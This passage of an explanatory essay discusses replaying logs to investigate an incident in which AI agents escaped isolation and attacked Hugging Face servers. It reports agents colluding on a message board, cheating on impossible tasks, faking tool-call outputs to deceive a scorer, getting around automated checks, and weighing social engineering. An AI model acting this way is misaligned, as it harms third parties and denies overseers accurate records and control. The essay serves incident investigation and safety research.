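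Another limit is that nearly all the transcripts come from agents that used the board. METR says that the agents who looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. To measure how much an impossible task raised the chance of joining, an investigator would also need transcripts from agents that had such tasks and never joined.

### The access METR asked for

In July, before it began work at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or environments to reconstruct the incident, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR acknowledges that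 a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Investigators of a real incident would ask what motives led to the misbehaviour, under what conditions it occurred, and which parts of the training produced those motives. Replay can help with the first two questions by changing what the agent reads and counting how often it still misbehaves. It can't show which parts of the training produced the motives, because the model is already fixed when the run begins. To find that out, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and measuring how the resulting model differs, which is far more expensive than replay.

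In a LessWrong forum discussion of the findings, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader complained that the investigators had no access to the main model and apparently couldn't run ablation experiments, which remove one factor at a time. The complaint is fair, but it concerns the terms of access more than the investigators' choices.

### Five changes worth testing

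With the models available, an investigator could test several explanations by changing one item in the logged runs:

| Change | Branch point | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The operator states that only the flag counts | Before the agent joins the attack | Whether the attack depended on the false belief about the scorer |
| The operator states that the task is broken and the agent may stop | Before the agent joins the attack | Whether it depended on the pressure of an impossible task |
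| The board contains no messages about the attack | When the agent first opens the board | Whether agents joined because others had |
| The agent has a tool for alerting a person | Before the agent joins the attack | Whether agents stayed silent because they saw no way to report |
| Another agent consents where it had objected | After an agent asks for permission | Whether the objection was what held the agent back |

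One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The impossible task and the peers' behavior are both possible causes of its decision. To separate their effects, the investigator would have to replay the run from this point with each one changed alone, with both changed, and with neither changed. At 20 continuations per group, that makes 80. If the agent continued the attack in nearly all of them, neither stated reason would have mattered much.

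The investigator should record attacks and cheating as separate outcomes. An agent that learned that only the flag counts would probably submit the flag it had worked out illegitimately, which would avert the attack but still be cheating.

Adding a reporting tool is a good change to test by replay because nothing more can be learned from reading the logs. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none of them did. Some saw no way to do it, while others thought it wasn't their job. If agents ignored a reporting tool in most continuations, the lack of a way to report would be a poor explanation for their silence. But a new tool is also a hint that somebody expects a report, so the control group should get an extra tool too, for an unrelated purpose.

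The last change in the table would test whether agents would have gone further, which was an excluded question. One agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset. It asked the board for consent, another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The investigator could replace the objection with an approval in the same style, redirect any email to a stub, and count how often the agent writes an email. Placebo reruns with the original objection would show how reliably the objection restrained the agent.

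Refusals should be replayed too. METR describes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part, and a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wondered what that agent's existence can tell us. Resuming the run repeatedly from just before the refusal, without changing anything, would show whether the agent refused by chance or whether something it had read made it act differently from the others.

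Replay could also test claims about safeguards. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. Anyone with the logs can check this by running the guardrails on the recorded actions. This wouldn't show whether the guardrails would have stopped the attack, because a blocked agent may look for a way around the block, and METR found agents frequently doing this with other automated checks. METR thinks the cyberattack filters, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the actions, but assessing this was outside its scope.

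For most of these tests, the investigator can sample the agent's next action without carrying it out, as Min and colleagues did in their study of summaries. This avoids having to rebuild Hugging Face's systems, and the agent can't attack anything. But agents change their decisions. One agreed to an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, later tried to postpone it by two hours, and then apparently decided to go ahead. A single sampled action would have shown only one of these decisions.

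### A model that nobody may run

The missing model is the hardest obstacle. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but models of similar size can behave differently. Running Sol from the logged prefixes would be a model swap, which would show what Sol does after reading another model's reasoning but could not establish why the original agents acted as they did.

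The investigator could also limit the replay to the agents that ran on Sol. The final search returned 122 of their transcripts, and OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without the cyber filters, as in the original test. The results would be useful in themselves because they would apply to Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

OpenAI had a plausible reason to lock the main model away, since its agents had escaped their isolation. But locking it away completely also removes the best evidence about why they escaped. If OpenAI still has the encrypted weights, it could let reviewers sample single actions from the model on a machine with no network connection.

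An agent's reasoning can also be hard to obtain. METR received it in full, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the published report, so METR had to paraphrase the rest. A company that rents a model may get only a summary of the reasoning. If the model reads its earlier reasoning at the next step, a prefix rebuilt from a summary will differ from the original prompt.

The agents' logs contain stolen credentials and records from private databases, so OpenAI can't simply publish them, and removing the secrets would alter the prompts. Outside researchers would therefore have to repeat any replay on OpenAI's premises, under terms set by the company they are investigating.

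### Logs that the agents had altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain tool calls that the agents faked. For these calls, the log shows one command, but the system ran another or returned an invented result. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The agents were practising ways to deceive an imagined scorer.

Feeding such a log back to the agent would still work, because the agent read the faked result in the original run too. Repeating the logged commands in a fresh environment would go wrong, because they are not the ones that ran. Comparing every output with the log, as Shen and colleagues do, would reveal a case like this one, but it could miss a careful forgery that changed the environment and printed the expected text. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind and can't rule out others.

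Resets left gaps as well. When an agent's container restarted, the agent returned to an earlier state, while its messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages under its name that it did not remember writing. An investigator who rebuilt its prompt from everything it had done would give the replayed agent memories the original had lost. METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

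Because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, METR estimated the time of each action from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When it hid known times and estimated them, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 90% were within about a minute. One error was about nine hours. These estimates are good enough for a history of the incident, but a replay may need more precision. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, so a one-minute error could change whether an objection arrives in time.

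### Twelve hundred agents on one board

The refund run had one agent and one shop, but in the Hugging Face case each agent's observations included messages from hundreds of other agents. If the investigator continues one agent and keeps the others' messages frozen as logged, the board soon stops matching what that agent does. The agent may ask a question that nobody in the log answered, or get a reply to a message it has not sent in the replay. Frozen messages are acceptable for a few actions after the branch point, but not for a day of work.

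Running all the agents again would avoid this, but it would be very expensive. Twenty replays of 1,200 agents would also give only 20 independent observations of whether the group attacks, not 24,000, because the agents in each replay influence one another.

Changing one agent may also have little effect on the group. One agent opened the main board about five hours after others had started a different one, and two agents separately thought of setting up personal mailboxes. Without the message that opened the main board, the agents would probably have found somewhere else to talk. If a replay without that message still ended in an attack, it would show only that the message wasn't needed, not that the board was unimportant. To test the board itself, the investigator would have to block every channel between the agents and rerun the group.

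### Systems that belong to others

OpenAI can't restore Hugging Face's servers to the state they were in on July 11. Running the agents against the live servers would be a second attack, and Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access by July 13 anyway. An investigator could ask Hugging Face for a copy of the affected systems with customer data removed, or build an imitation, but either would respond to some requests differently from the original systems.

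Such differences matter more with these agents than with a refund agent, because these agents probed everything they could reach and would make many calls that are not in the log. A language model could simulate the missing services, but Liu and colleagues found that models often make mistakes when an action changes several things at once. The agents might take such a mistake for a weakness they could exploit and pursue it for hours.

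### Agents that notice the replay

Agents that recognise a test may behave differently from agents that believe their actions are real. The agents in this case knew from the start that they were in a benchmark, so a replay only has to hide that it is a replay. An agent might become suspicious if the date is a month later than its notes suggest, or if a service that used to fail now responds every time. These agents were unusually likely to notice, because they spent days studying how the evaluation worked.

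Placebo reruns offer a partial check. If almost every agent in a certain position joined the attack in July, but only half do so in unchanged continuations, the rebuilt situation must differ from the original in some way that matters, possibly because the agents recognise the replay. The investigator can also search the agents' reasoning for remarks about being in a replay, although an agent may notice without writing it down. If agents notice equally often in both groups of continuations, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but it describes agents that know they are being replayed.

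A model trained after August 2026 may have read the published reports about the message board and the attack, and could recognise the situation from the agents' peculiar vocabulary. This is another reason to keep the original model instead of replaying its logs with a newer one.

### What an operator would have to keep

Most of these gaps arose before anyone knew there would be an investigation. The list below is shorter than a full replay log, but if any one of these records is missing, some of the tests above become impossible or much weaker.

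| Record | What happened to it in this case |
|---|---|
| The model, its settings and safety filters, and a safe way to run it | OpenAI withdrew the main model |
| Every prompt, reply, piece of reasoning and tool result, stored where the agent can't reach it | Resets removed parts, and agents faked some tool calls |
| The time of every action | The transcripts had approximate start and end times only |
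| Every message between agents, with its author and readers | Agents used several channels, and METR had to trace authors by searching the transcripts |
| A copy of any service the agents share | OpenAI replaced the package store on July 6, which erased an earlier message board |
| The reason each run ended | Many agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, and METR does not know why |
| A sample of runs in which nothing went wrong | METR's transcripts cover the agents that used the board |

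The last record is the easiest to overlook, because an operator with limited storage will want to delete uneventful runs first. Keeping a random sample of these runs would be enough to estimate how often agents with impossible tasks never looked for the board.

A business that rents its model, like the shop with the refund agent, can keep all of these records except the model. It would need the provider to promise to keep the exact version available for some months after a serious failure. Otherwise, the shop may have a complete log of the wrong payment but be unable to continue the run with the same model.
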